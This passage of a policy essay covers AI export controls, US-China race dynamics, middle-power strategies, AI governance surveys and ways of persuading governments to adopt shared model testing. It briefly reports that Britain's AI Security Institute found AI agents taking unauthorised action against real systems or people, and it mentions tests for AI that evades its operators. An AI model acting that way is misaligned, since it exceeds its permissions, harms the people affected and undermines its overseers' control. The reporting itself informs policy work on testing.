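A two-year lead would look alarming to China. If AI models' hacking capability doubles every five months, the leader's would be about 28 times China's, compared with three times today.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, controls that double the lead but also double the enmity between the teams leave the leader just as careless as before. The follower may become more careless, as participants who fell behind in the race experiment did. If the follower's models can cause harm without being the best in the world, some of that harm will reach the country that imposed the controls.

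The real-world evidence is mixed. Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains when they first moved towards inclusion in the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The two governments still planned a dialogue on AI risks for September, so the existing controls hadn't ended all cooperation. China has also retaliated in kind by restricting exports of critical minerals during a trade dispute, though it then relented. According to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, China controls 98 per cent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 per cent of rare earths, which go into nearly every part of the AI supply chain. The Institute for Progress's estimates of the lead don't account for the risk that chip controls provoke this kind of retaliation.

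### Restraint, deterrence and winning outright

In their CSIS essay, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for restraint. They think a gap in AI matters only if it is large enough to threaten American security at home, and that nuclear weapons and geography protect the country very well. They would invest in domestic data, compute and energy, use fewer punitive trade measures, and build economic partnerships that secure chips and minerals.

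Restraint towards China is a low-regret policy if AI is mainly an economic technology, because the United States would keep its own strengths and avoid a costly trade conflict. It is a very high-regret policy if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by locating submarines or disabling command systems. Lonergan and Jensen favour permissive rules at home, so the domestic AI race would continue even with restraint towards China.

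In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seems close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals can sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. The strategy also includes competitiveness, such as domestic chip production, and non-proliferation, which means tracking chips and guarding model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

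On this theory, a lead is useful until it becomes large enough to tempt a rival to attack, as a two-year lead just before superintelligence would. But a government may not be able to see how close its rival is, and a mistaken strike could start a war. The theory also depends on data centres staying vulnerable, whereas Mazarr wants to disperse and harden them so that an attack would fail. Still, chip tracking looks better under this strategy than as a way to beat China, because both countries want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

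American Global Strategies wants the United States to win outright, and expects the country that innovates and spreads its technology fastest to win. It recommends a "big bang" of deregulation, more electricity, easier immigration for skilled people and worldwide exports of American AI. It calls attempts to slow China counterproductive and would limit export controls to a few chokepoints.

So the most ambitious of the three strategies is also sceptical of broad controls. Its weakness is that it treats safety rules mainly as a burden. Speeding up the leader and slowing down the follower both lengthen a lead, but speeding up the leader also brings dangerous AI sooner. American Global Strategies and CSIS nonetheless agree on several measures that improve America's position whatever China does: more domestic energy and compute, reliable foreign supplies and openness to talent from abroad.

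### What China is trying to do

China's published plans give more space to using AI than to reaching superintelligence first. The goal of its 2017 AI development plan was for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for the "AI+" initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The guidelines set penetration targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

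The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), adopted in October 2025, place more urgency on chips. They call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, including integrated circuits. They also call for using AI across the economy and for stronger laws and ethical rules to govern it.

These documents are consistent with a focus on adoption, but they don't rule out a race. A government wouldn't announce a secret programme, and the same domestic chips could run factories or train a frontier model.

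For China, spreading AI through industry, expanding the grid and training engineers are low-regret for the same reasons as elsewhere. Safety assessments can be low-regret too, now that regulators have made them faster. A domestic chip industry is much more expensive, but it is worthwhile protection against American export controls, which the next president could restore even if Washington relaxed them now. Releasing model weights openly wins foreign users at little cost, though nobody can recall the weights if a model proves dangerous. Restricting mineral exports is the riskiest of China's tools, because it gives other countries a reason to develop their own supplies.

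| American measure | Purpose in Washington | Likely view in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| More electricity and data centres | Build capacity at home | Ordinary competition |
| Protection of model weights | Prevent theft | Defensive, and worth copying |
| Measures against distillation | Stop free-riding | A barrier to a standard technique |
| Chip tracking | Stop smuggling | Foreign surveillance of Chinese data centres |
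| Chip and equipment bans | Buy time | An attempt to keep China behind |

In the lower rows of the table, the two governments' precautions work against each other. American controls make Chinese chip factories a safer investment, and the factories gradually make the controls less effective. Each government can honestly call its own policy low-regret if it treats the other's behaviour as fixed.

### When controls are a bet

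Suppose a chip ban would add eight months to the American lead if transformative AI arrives within five years, but would shorten the lead by x months if it arrives later, because China would by then have built its own supply. The ban then has a regret of x months if AI arrives late, and allowing sales has a regret of eight months if it arrives early. Minimax regret therefore favours the ban whenever x is less than eight. A government that wants the largest expected lead and accepts Ord's 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years should choose the ban only if x is less than two. At even odds, the limit is eight again.

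Nobody knows x, though strong equipment controls would reduce it. The calculation also assumes every month of lead is a benefit, which is true only if someone uses the time well.

Chip and equipment controls can be low-regret if China is already racing or would have built its own chips at about the same pace anyway, if its retaliation stays mild, and if American law or an agreement reserves part of the lead for safety. They are not low-regret if AI arrives late, if China mainly wants to use AI and the controls push it into a race, or if American companies use the extra time to compete with one another. These last conditions are plausible enough that a government shouldn't present a campaign for a two-year lead as low-regret. Enforcing existing rules against smuggling and helping companies detect distillation are much easier to defend, because they cost little and add less to the conflict.

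Fist and colleagues acknowledge that even a two-year lead would be fragile, because someone could steal the leading model's weights and efficiency gains will eventually let others reach the same capabilities. If Congress passes the 18-month Blackwell ban, its expiry will be a good time to check how many advanced chips Chinese factories are making and whether American developers used any of the time for safety.

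## What can countries without leading AI developers do?

While the United States and China compete over AI, most other countries are their customers. When American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, users in allied countries lost both models too, and their governments had no say in the decision. Most of these countries also depend on American chips, which the US government can also restrict through export controls.

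These countries bear risks they can't control. Developers determine what a model can do during training, which happens mostly in the United States or China, but criminals can use the model anywhere. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that countries without their own frontier models will by default take on all of AI's risks and get very little of the benefit. This is partly because American developers' revenue adds to the American tax base, as Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out. Washington can use that tax money to support workers who lose their jobs to AI, while other governments would have to find the money elsewhere.

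Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a choice between dependency and weakness. Adopting foreign AI lets the supplier withhold its best models, worsen the terms or steal data, while a country that avoids it falls behind. Openly released models make this choice less stark because nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded. However, the country still needs chips to run it, and the next model may not be free.

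### Four approaches

In February 2026 Chatham House, a British foreign affairs think tank, set out four approaches for middle powers.

| Approach | Example | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines | Large investment in one or two areas | Nobody knows which niches will matter in the 2030s |
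| Align with one superpower | The United Arab Emirates, with the United States | Less freedom to act, and no access to the rival's technology | The superpower can change the terms |
| Share resources with other middle powers | The European Union | Joint funding and less national control | Large groups are hard to coordinate |
| Hedge by combining several suppliers | Japan | Skilled staff to make different systems work together | All the suppliers' governments may become suspicious |

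Specialising is the closest to a low-regret strategy, because a good robot maker or chip supplier earns money however quickly AI advances. But the country also has to keep the company. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss. RUSI, a British defence think tank, still counts DeepMind among Britain's strengths because it is based in London. Both views are partly right, since the jobs and expertise stayed in Britain but the US government has more power over Google than the British government does.

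Aligning with a superpower is the quickest way to get good models, but Chatham House acknowledges the risk that the superpower will become unwilling or unable to supply them. It advises countries to get guarantees in writing and to keep enough technical staff to switch suppliers. Keeping those staff is useful under all four approaches.

### Should middle powers train their own frontier models?

Most of the main proposals advise against it.

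| Proposal | Where middle powers should compete | National frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* | Using AI throughout industry and the armed forces | No |
| Leicht, in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* | Industries that AI can't easily replace | No, only enough compute to run essential models |
| Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning* | Adapting governments and economies to frontier AI | No |
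| Brookings | Industrial AI for critical and regulated services | Not to match the leaders, but some joint training |

RUSI argues that for most work, from shipbuilding to health care, a model close to the best is good enough if people use it. It proposes a partnership in which Britain and Canada would fund defence AI, buy and test systems together, run joint war games and exchange staff. Leicht and Ball agree about adoption, but they give more attention to what governments would have to change. In their executive summary, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, they ask how middle powers can guarantee their access to foreign models and support citizens when income moves from wages to foreign companies' profits. They call these questions uncomfortable, and subsidising adoption alone won't answer either of them.

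Leicht argues that countries should find a niche because abundant intelligence makes other things scarce. AI may design a vaccine, but somebody still has to test it and build the factory. If AI multiplies what a factory can produce, an ally with many factories becomes more useful to the United States, which has a reason to offer model access in return. If AI falls short of expectations, the ally still has a better industry.

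But a country can lose its niche by using it as a threat, because that gives customers a reason to replace it. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Offering access to the niche as part of a trade is probably safer.

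Brookings focuses on industry because American platforms are less established in factories than in offices. China is a tougher competitor there, since it accounted for 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. Brookings therefore recommends selling to hospitals, power grid operators, ports and other buyers that care more about who controls a system than about its price. The plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but governments could spend the money in stages, and a better-run power grid would be useful even if the rest of the plan failed.

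All four proposals depend on someone continuing to supply good models. How much a delay in getting them would hurt depends on the speed of AI progress. Leicht points out that if a new product takes 24 months to reach the market anyway, learning of the discovery behind it a few months late may not matter. If factories and laboratories became much faster, the country with the newest model could improve its products again before its competitors had caught up, and its advantage would compound.

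By June 2026 Leicht had concluded that a country needs its own frontier model to be certain of keeping access to frontier AI. He estimated that a group of allied democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years, and that each six months of delay would add roughly $100 billion. By that estimate, the total is now about $600 billion, or $150 billion a year. Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, an average of $140 billion each, so the allies together would spend about as much a year as one of these companies.

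The project would also need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and, at least at first, American coding agents. Washington could block both, or retaliate by imposing tariffs or sharing less intelligence. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

The price is like an insurance premium. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that the United States will cut its allies off, and a 1 in 4 chance that their project will reach the frontier in time. If the two are independent, the insurance pays out in 5 per cent of cases. To justify $600 billion, it would have to prevent a loss of at least $12 trillion, more than half of the EU's annual output. This ignores income from selling the model and any bargaining power gained by starting the project. Losing access to superintelligence might cost that much, but losing access to slightly better office software wouldn't, so the project is a bet on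 very capable AI. Renting enough domestic compute to run openly released models in an emergency would insure against less, but at a tiny fraction of the price.

### Britain, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

More than 60 countries have published national AI strategies, but only a handful have set aside money for sovereign compute, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). Britain, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have committed money, for quite different purposes.

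**Britain** has unusual access to frontier models. Its AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models this year, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). The government also buys stakes in AI companies through its Sovereign AI unit, which works like a venture capital fund. In November, the unit and the state-owned British Business Bank invested in Fractile, which is developing AI chips (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). In June, the previous prime minister announced a compute strategy alongside £1.1 billion for the chip industry (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). In October, the chancellor announced a package for AI adoption, British AI companies and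 security (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

Electricity constraints could undo much of this. Some British data centre projects face a 15-year wait for a grid connection, and industrial power costs three times as much as in the United States. Under Toby Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038, transformative AI would probably arrive before a site that began a 15-year wait today could open. Britain also has no law requiring developers of general-purpose models to submit to testing, so the institute's access depends on their goodwill.

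**South Korea** wants to control every layer of AI, from chips to applications. In June 2025 it announced $75 billion of investment in sovereign AI, according to Chatham House. Even if all of that went into one model, it would cover only about an eighth of Leicht's updated estimate. Korean developers have still done well for their size. According to science ministry figures cited by Brookings, South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, though the Korean models weren't on par with the best. South Korea is also a leading producer of the memory chips that AI data centres need, which probably give it more bargaining power than its models do.

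South Korea has binding rules for AI developers too. Its law covers the most powerful models only if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, are state of the art and pose a severe enough risk (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so a developer can fall under the stricter European duties but not the Korean ones.

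**The UAE** has cheap electricity and plentiful capital. It has committed $200 billion to AI infrastructure, and Abu Dhabi is to host a one-gigawatt data centre cluster, OpenAI's first Stargate site outside the United States. The UAE gains compute and privileged access to American models. But owning the data centre wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the export order applied to the model wherever the customer was. At home, the UAE regulates AI mostly through guidance. Its central bank's AI guidance isn't formally law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

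| Commitment | If AI advances faster than expected | If AI advances more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: testing institute | More valuable, if developers keep giving it access | Still useful to people who buy AI |
| Britain: stakes in chip companies | Their products may come too late | Could pay off, if the companies stay British |
| South Korea: memory chips | Demand rises | Demand falls, but phones and computers still need memory |
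| South Korea: national models | Likely to fall further behind | Good enough for many uses, and easier to keep up to date |
| UAE: large data centres | Very valuable, as long as Washington cooperates | Could stand partly empty |

Britain's testing and South Korea's memory chips are the lowest-regret strategies. The Emirati data centres have the widest range of possible outcomes, though the UAE has so much capital that it can afford a loss more easily than most countries. Faster grid connections would be the most useful addition to Britain's strategy, and would also help factories and homes.

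### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues searched for rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 countries and territories, ending their search on 30 July 2026. They read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, and recorded each provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, testing models, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. Where a completed search found nothing, they recorded an absence. Claude proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

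The search produced 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of them, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

| Subject | What Schwab and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Testing | 136 provisions, of which 6 are in binding law; 90 allow or require self-assessment |
| Prohibitions | 127, of which 90 ban or limit a use and 24 a capability |
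| Incident reporting | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have no duty of their own |

In the sample, no developer outside the EU has a binding duty to report serious incidents to a government. The report's abstract says that only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but its detailed findings also count a South Korean provision.

The numbers describe written texts, which can differ from practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a count of binding laws makes Japan look more permissive than it is. The study also leaves out defence. Its categories come partly from the EU's own law, which helps explain why the EU scores so well. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, partly because they could read the languages, so the percentages don't apply to middle powers in general.

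Most of the enforceable rules apply to companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, because existing regulators already supervise them. This makes sense for countries that can't license the developers, but old reporting duties may not cover new kinds of failure. For example, a bank that has to report data breaches and service outages might not have to report an AI agent that behaves dangerously without causing either.

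### Do they make the race more dangerous?

Like a subsidised developer, a national model adds little danger while it stays well behind the frontier, but an allied project that caught up would add another competitor to the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' basic model, with µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent, while a seventh raises it only from 83 to 86 per cent. The second case is the better guide because several American and Chinese companies are already close to the frontier. A race with an ally may also involve less enmity.

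Forethought suggests a different use of the allies' bargaining power. Middle powers would first insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms that American companies get, which would help them keep their economic and military strength. They would then use that strength to make sure that any American or Chinese superintelligence refuses to help disempower them. This plan would not add another country to the AI race, but it would be hard to enforce because outsiders would need to inspect the models of a much stronger country.

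Testing is the clearest way for smaller countries to reduce danger. In July 2026 Britain's institute reported 19 events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Developers anywhere can learn from such findings. Eleven jurisdictions in the study have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Governments could give the others that power by changing their legal mandates, without building anything new. But if these bodies used the power badly, they might lose the voluntary access that Britain depends on.

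### Buying and building together

European technology alliances have a mixed record. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which became a successful aircraft maker, with Gaia-X, an attempt to build a shared European cloud and data system. Airbus had its own capital, binding orders from its first customers and responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X had a standards association and little money, and no single party was responsible for a product. It never produced a competitor to the big American cloud companies.

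The EU's planned gigafactories have more money than Gaia-X, but their public funding has shrunk. The EU originally hoped to raise €20 billion for them, but the July 2026 tender offers up to €10 billion from the EU and its member states and relies on private investors for the rest. The first sites should open around mid-2028. If the early forecasts for very capable AI are right, that could be too late to help Europe deal with its arrival. Member states are also still competing to host the sites.

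Joint purchasing could start sooner because governments already have the budgets. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Committing 1 per cent of that to AI systems from participating countries would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public funding for the gigafactories. Companies could borrow against the orders, as Airbus did. But hospitals might have to buy worse systems to support a political project, and trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers. Brookings therefore proposes also opening the tenders to Japanese and South Korean companies, and basing the requirements on security and performance.

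Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project that has attracted investment from 44 companies and organisations to build models for robots and industry. Noetra has a defined product and possible customers, but the United States could still restrict the Nvidia chips it plans to use. Its planned cluster would have about 27,500 of these chips, less than 1 per cent of the number in Leicht's estimate for a frontier project, though Noetra's are a newer type.

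New alliances are forming quickly. Britain said in April that it would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In November, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden joined France in setting up an AI defence centre (The Express Tribune, *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense*, 2026). It is too early to know whether either effort will produce practical results.

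The United States and China are also recruiting countries into their own AI groups. The American-led Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains, had 24 signatories by September. China's World AI Cooperation Organisation grew from 29 to 38 members by August (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). A draft American letter, which Washington may never have sent, said that Pax Silica members couldn't also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Brookings worries that this wording could cover an independent alliance of middle powers, even one with no connection to China.

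Shared tests for government purchases would be a less provocative first step. Japan's 2026 purchasing rules for generative AI already require checks before a system goes into use and again after a major update. If Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea accepted the same tests, a developer could sell to all four governments after passing once, but would lose all four as customers if it failed. That would give their testing institutes some influence over developers without a new law or a frontier model.

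## How can the case be made to different governments?

Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea will accept the same AI tests only if each government sees its own reason to do so. The same is true of most low-regret measures, so an adviser who wants several governments to adopt one needs to know what each already hopes to get from AI.

### What governments say they want

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) looked for a national AI strategy in each of 205 states and found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025. They analysed 74 documents, excluding those that weren't public or weren't in English and counting updated versions separately. For each document, they recorded which goals, methods and principles appeared, along with the supporting passages.

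| What appears in the strategy | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

The counts record whether a strategy mentions a subject, not how much the government cares about it, so a single paragraph on ethics counts as much as a long chapter. Faveri and Bhasin point out that national security may score low because many governments deal with it in separate defence documents. The strategies are also fairly old, as governments had published 51 of the 74 by the end of 2022, and ChatGPT only came out that November.

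Even so, the economic case for a policy clearly fits most governments' written strategies. An adviser who opens with human rights or catastrophe raises a subject that most strategies leave out. The goal of becoming a leader is harder to satisfy, because 59 strategies include it and few countries can lead the world. Some governments have narrower aims. Kenya, for example, wants to be Africa's leading AI hub.

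A smaller analysis supports this. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) found that the most coherent strategies linked their competitiveness goals closely to funding, while ethical goals often lacked matching rules. This is weak evidence because the paper gives its sample only as "15-20" strategies.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) is the best study of poorer countries. It covers 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with the strategies of 13 countries and the Union. All 14 strategies heavily emphasize development. Attention to safety ranged from high in Nigeria and Morocco to low in six countries, and mostly concerned disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and jobs. Hardly anyone discussed the concentration of power or the risks of much more capable AI.

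Ethiopia's written strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." An adviser who had read only the strategy might make the mistake of opening the meeting with safety.

AI safety can seem like a luxury to governments that are short of money for health care and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree, but reply that the harms have already begun. For example, altered audio clips helped to inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. A minister who has lived through that may well pay for a team to investigate faked recordings, and the same team could later take reports of other AI incidents.

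### Four audiences

In **Washington**, the usual arguments are about leadership and security. The White House's stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in AI. Senator Ted Cruz, whom Abiri quotes as an example of race rhetoric against regulation, wants to "outrace" China instead of adopting European-style rules. People who worry about AI risks also use security language. In January, two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met with security experts to discuss which "no-regrets" actions the government could take against misuse, proliferation and loss of control (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

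American politicians can cite public support for either approach. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

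These results are compatible because RAND asked about leadership without mentioning any tradeoff, whereas Change Research made people choose. A third poll, reported in Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, also found more support for guardrails than for leading China, but it was commissioned by a coalition of artists whose work AI threatens.

In **Beijing**, officials talk about development together with security. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counts how often principles appear in Chinese AI policy. National strategic development has 112 mentions, technological sovereignty 98, and "security and controllability" 86, but privacy has only 36. The percentages published with these counts add up to 107, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. The passages on security refer more often to state security than to reducing risks. The Chinese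 word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a foreign visitor who proposes cooperation on "AI safety" may seem to be discussing state security, and would do better to name the accident that both sides want to prevent.

In **Brussels**, the main arguments are sovereignty and growth. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) cites Mügge's finding that European discussion of AI sovereignty gives more weight to legal independence and competitiveness than to citizens' own control. Tran thinks a government should also ask whether it could still change course. A ministry that owns its data centre may still be unable to leave its cloud supplier without rewriting software, moving large datasets and retraining staff. On this view, a government can buy sovereignty in modest amounts, for example through contracts that make switching cheaper. Such contracts would be useful whatever happens to AI.

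Other **middle powers** mostly need access to chips and models, so an argument about bargaining power suits them. The United Arab Emirates understood early that it could offer money and energy, and negotiated with Washington on that basis. A country with good factories or hospitals could ask what AI developers would give to work with them.

### Finance, defence and industry ministries

Governments also disagree internally. President Trump's June order on testing frontier models gives tasks to agencies including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The NSA belongs to the Defense Department and the standards institute to the Commerce Department, so one policy had to make sense to officials responsible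 for money, defence and industry.

| Ministry | What it answers for | Argument for testing models | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Spending and tax revenue | The budget is small, and the testers can help departments buy AI even if progress stalls | The testers will ask for more every year |
| Defence | Surprise by an enemy | Officials learn what a model can do before an enemy uses it | The results should stay secret |
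| Industry | Companies' sales and jobs | One recognised test could replace several | Releases will be late |

The table is an inference from what each ministry does. There seems to be no published study of how finance, defence and industry officials respond to different arguments about AI.

The three arguments can undermine one another. If the defence ministry keeps the results secret, companies can't show them to customers, and the industry ministry loses its reason to support the policy. If the finance ministry sets the budget cap too low, the testers will miss their deadlines. Writing one note for all three ministries is safer than promising each something different, because ministers will compare those promises in cabinet.

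### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Earlier that week the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

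The British institute still does much of its original work under its new name, including testing models before release. Its July 2026 findings about agents that took unauthorised action would have suited the old name just as well. It has also remained much better funded than the American institute. The new name probably helped protect it politically, though nobody can know how it would have done under the old one.

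The change led officials to give somewhat less attention to people worried about biased algorithms. The word "security" also suggests an enemy, which makes it harder to explain why British testers should ever share a finding with Chinese ones.

### Which arguments can rivals hear together?

An adviser who works with several governments should expect each to find out what the others were told, and only some arguments remain persuasive once that happens.

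An adviser who tells two rival countries that a subsidy will put each further ahead in AI has made two promises that can't both come true. Suppose a country's lead is its AI capability minus its rival's. If both countries pay for the subsidy and gain the same amount, neither lead changes, and both have less time to test their models. Arguments about accidents don't have this problem, because preventing an accident at a Chinese laboratory doesn't make an accident at an American laboratory more likely.

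| Argument | Can an adviser make it to both rivals openly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "This protects you from accidents" | Yes | Each side gains when the other does it too |
| "This keeps dangerous models away from criminals" | Yes | A stolen model can harm either country |
| "This keeps your options open" | Mostly | It fails if one side wants the option of dominating the other |
| "This makes you less dependent on foreigners" | Only in part | The foreign supplier loses sales and influence |
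| "This keeps you ahead of them" | No | One side's gain is the other's loss |

The United States and China have already publicly accepted the accident argument. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to Wu (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They did so despite disputes over tariffs and rare earths. The White House said the leaders had also settled on the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and the talks became the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

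A communication channel requires very little of either government, so the agreement doesn't show that the argument would persuade either one to give up something valuable. Wu reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's statement had few details.

Many policies serve both an interest that governments share and the advantage of one country. Protecting model weights, for example, keeps them from terrorists and also preserves the leading country's advantage. If an adviser stressed that advantage in Washington and mentioned only terrorists in Beijing, a leaked memo from Washington would make the argument in Beijing look like a trick. The adviser can lead with terrorists in both places and acknowledge that the policy also helps the leader.

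### Testing models before release, in four capitals

The recent history of pre-release testing shows how the same basic policy takes different forms.

| Government | Argument that fits | Form of the policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Testing protects the country from AI-driven cyberattacks | Voluntary early access for up to 30 days | Officials can turn "voluntary" into pressure |
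| China | Development needs AI that stays controllable | Compulsory security assessments | Tests may focus on state security more than on accidents |
| European Union | Europe should be able to check foreign models for itself | Legal duties, plus access agreements | Most frontier developers are American |
| Britain | Testing gives the country early knowledge and influence | Voluntary access for a public institute | Developers can withdraw their goodwill |

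In **Washington**, the leadership argument nearly defeated the policy. In May, President Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. He signed the voluntary version less than two weeks later, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

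PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out that the order was close in structure to the Biden-era requirement that the same administration had revoked in January 2025. The main differences were that companies could refuse the review and that the order was worded in terms of security and innovation. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in Washington and Brussels after its launch in April. That gave the administration a reason to reverse itself, and the new wording probably made it easier to do so.

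Even with the softer wording, the law firm Skadden told its clients that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

In **Beijing**, the government already requires testing, so the argument can focus on what the tests should cover. Checks for AI that evades its operators would fit under "controllability", a term Chinese officials already use. American and Chinese testers could compare methods for such checks without showing each other their models.

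In **Brussels**, the problem is access to models. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic to access Mythos, according to PPC Land. The agreement gives a government that cares about sovereignty a good reason to employ its own testers. Without them, it would have to trust what an American company or the American government says about a model that European banks might use.

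**London** has had the access for longer, so an adviser there would be asking the government to keep an advantage, which is usually easier than asking for something new. But the advantage disappears if every ally gets the same access, so a minister who mainly wants privileged status for Britain may be a poor advocate for shared testing.

Reasons that persuade one government can weaken the case to another. The NSA's director decides which American models fall under the order, and the NSA also spies on foreign governments. Chinese officials therefore have grounds to suspect that an agency with early access to a powerful hacking model will do more than check its safety. Putting CAISI in charge of any tests discussed with other countries would make the accident argument more believable.

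### What the experiments show

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the best experiment on persuading politicians about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all American state legislators, more than 7,300 of them. Each office received one of six messages at random. The message contained a story, expert information or just the think tank's background, and it presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

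The researchers measured whether anyone clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the background message, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the background message, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to stories. The difference between expert information and stories is too small to matter. Ethical messages did as well as economic ones in both parties.

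Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, and so did those in states with less experience of AI policy. An adviser with little time might therefore try well-staffed legislatures that haven't yet passed an AI law.

The study is good evidence about getting legislators' attention, but it measured clicks rather than votes, and staff may have done the clicking. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when most legislators had no fixed view on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) has since examined how AI policy became partisan in state legislatures after at first looking bipartisan. The finding that both parties responded alike may therefore no longer hold.

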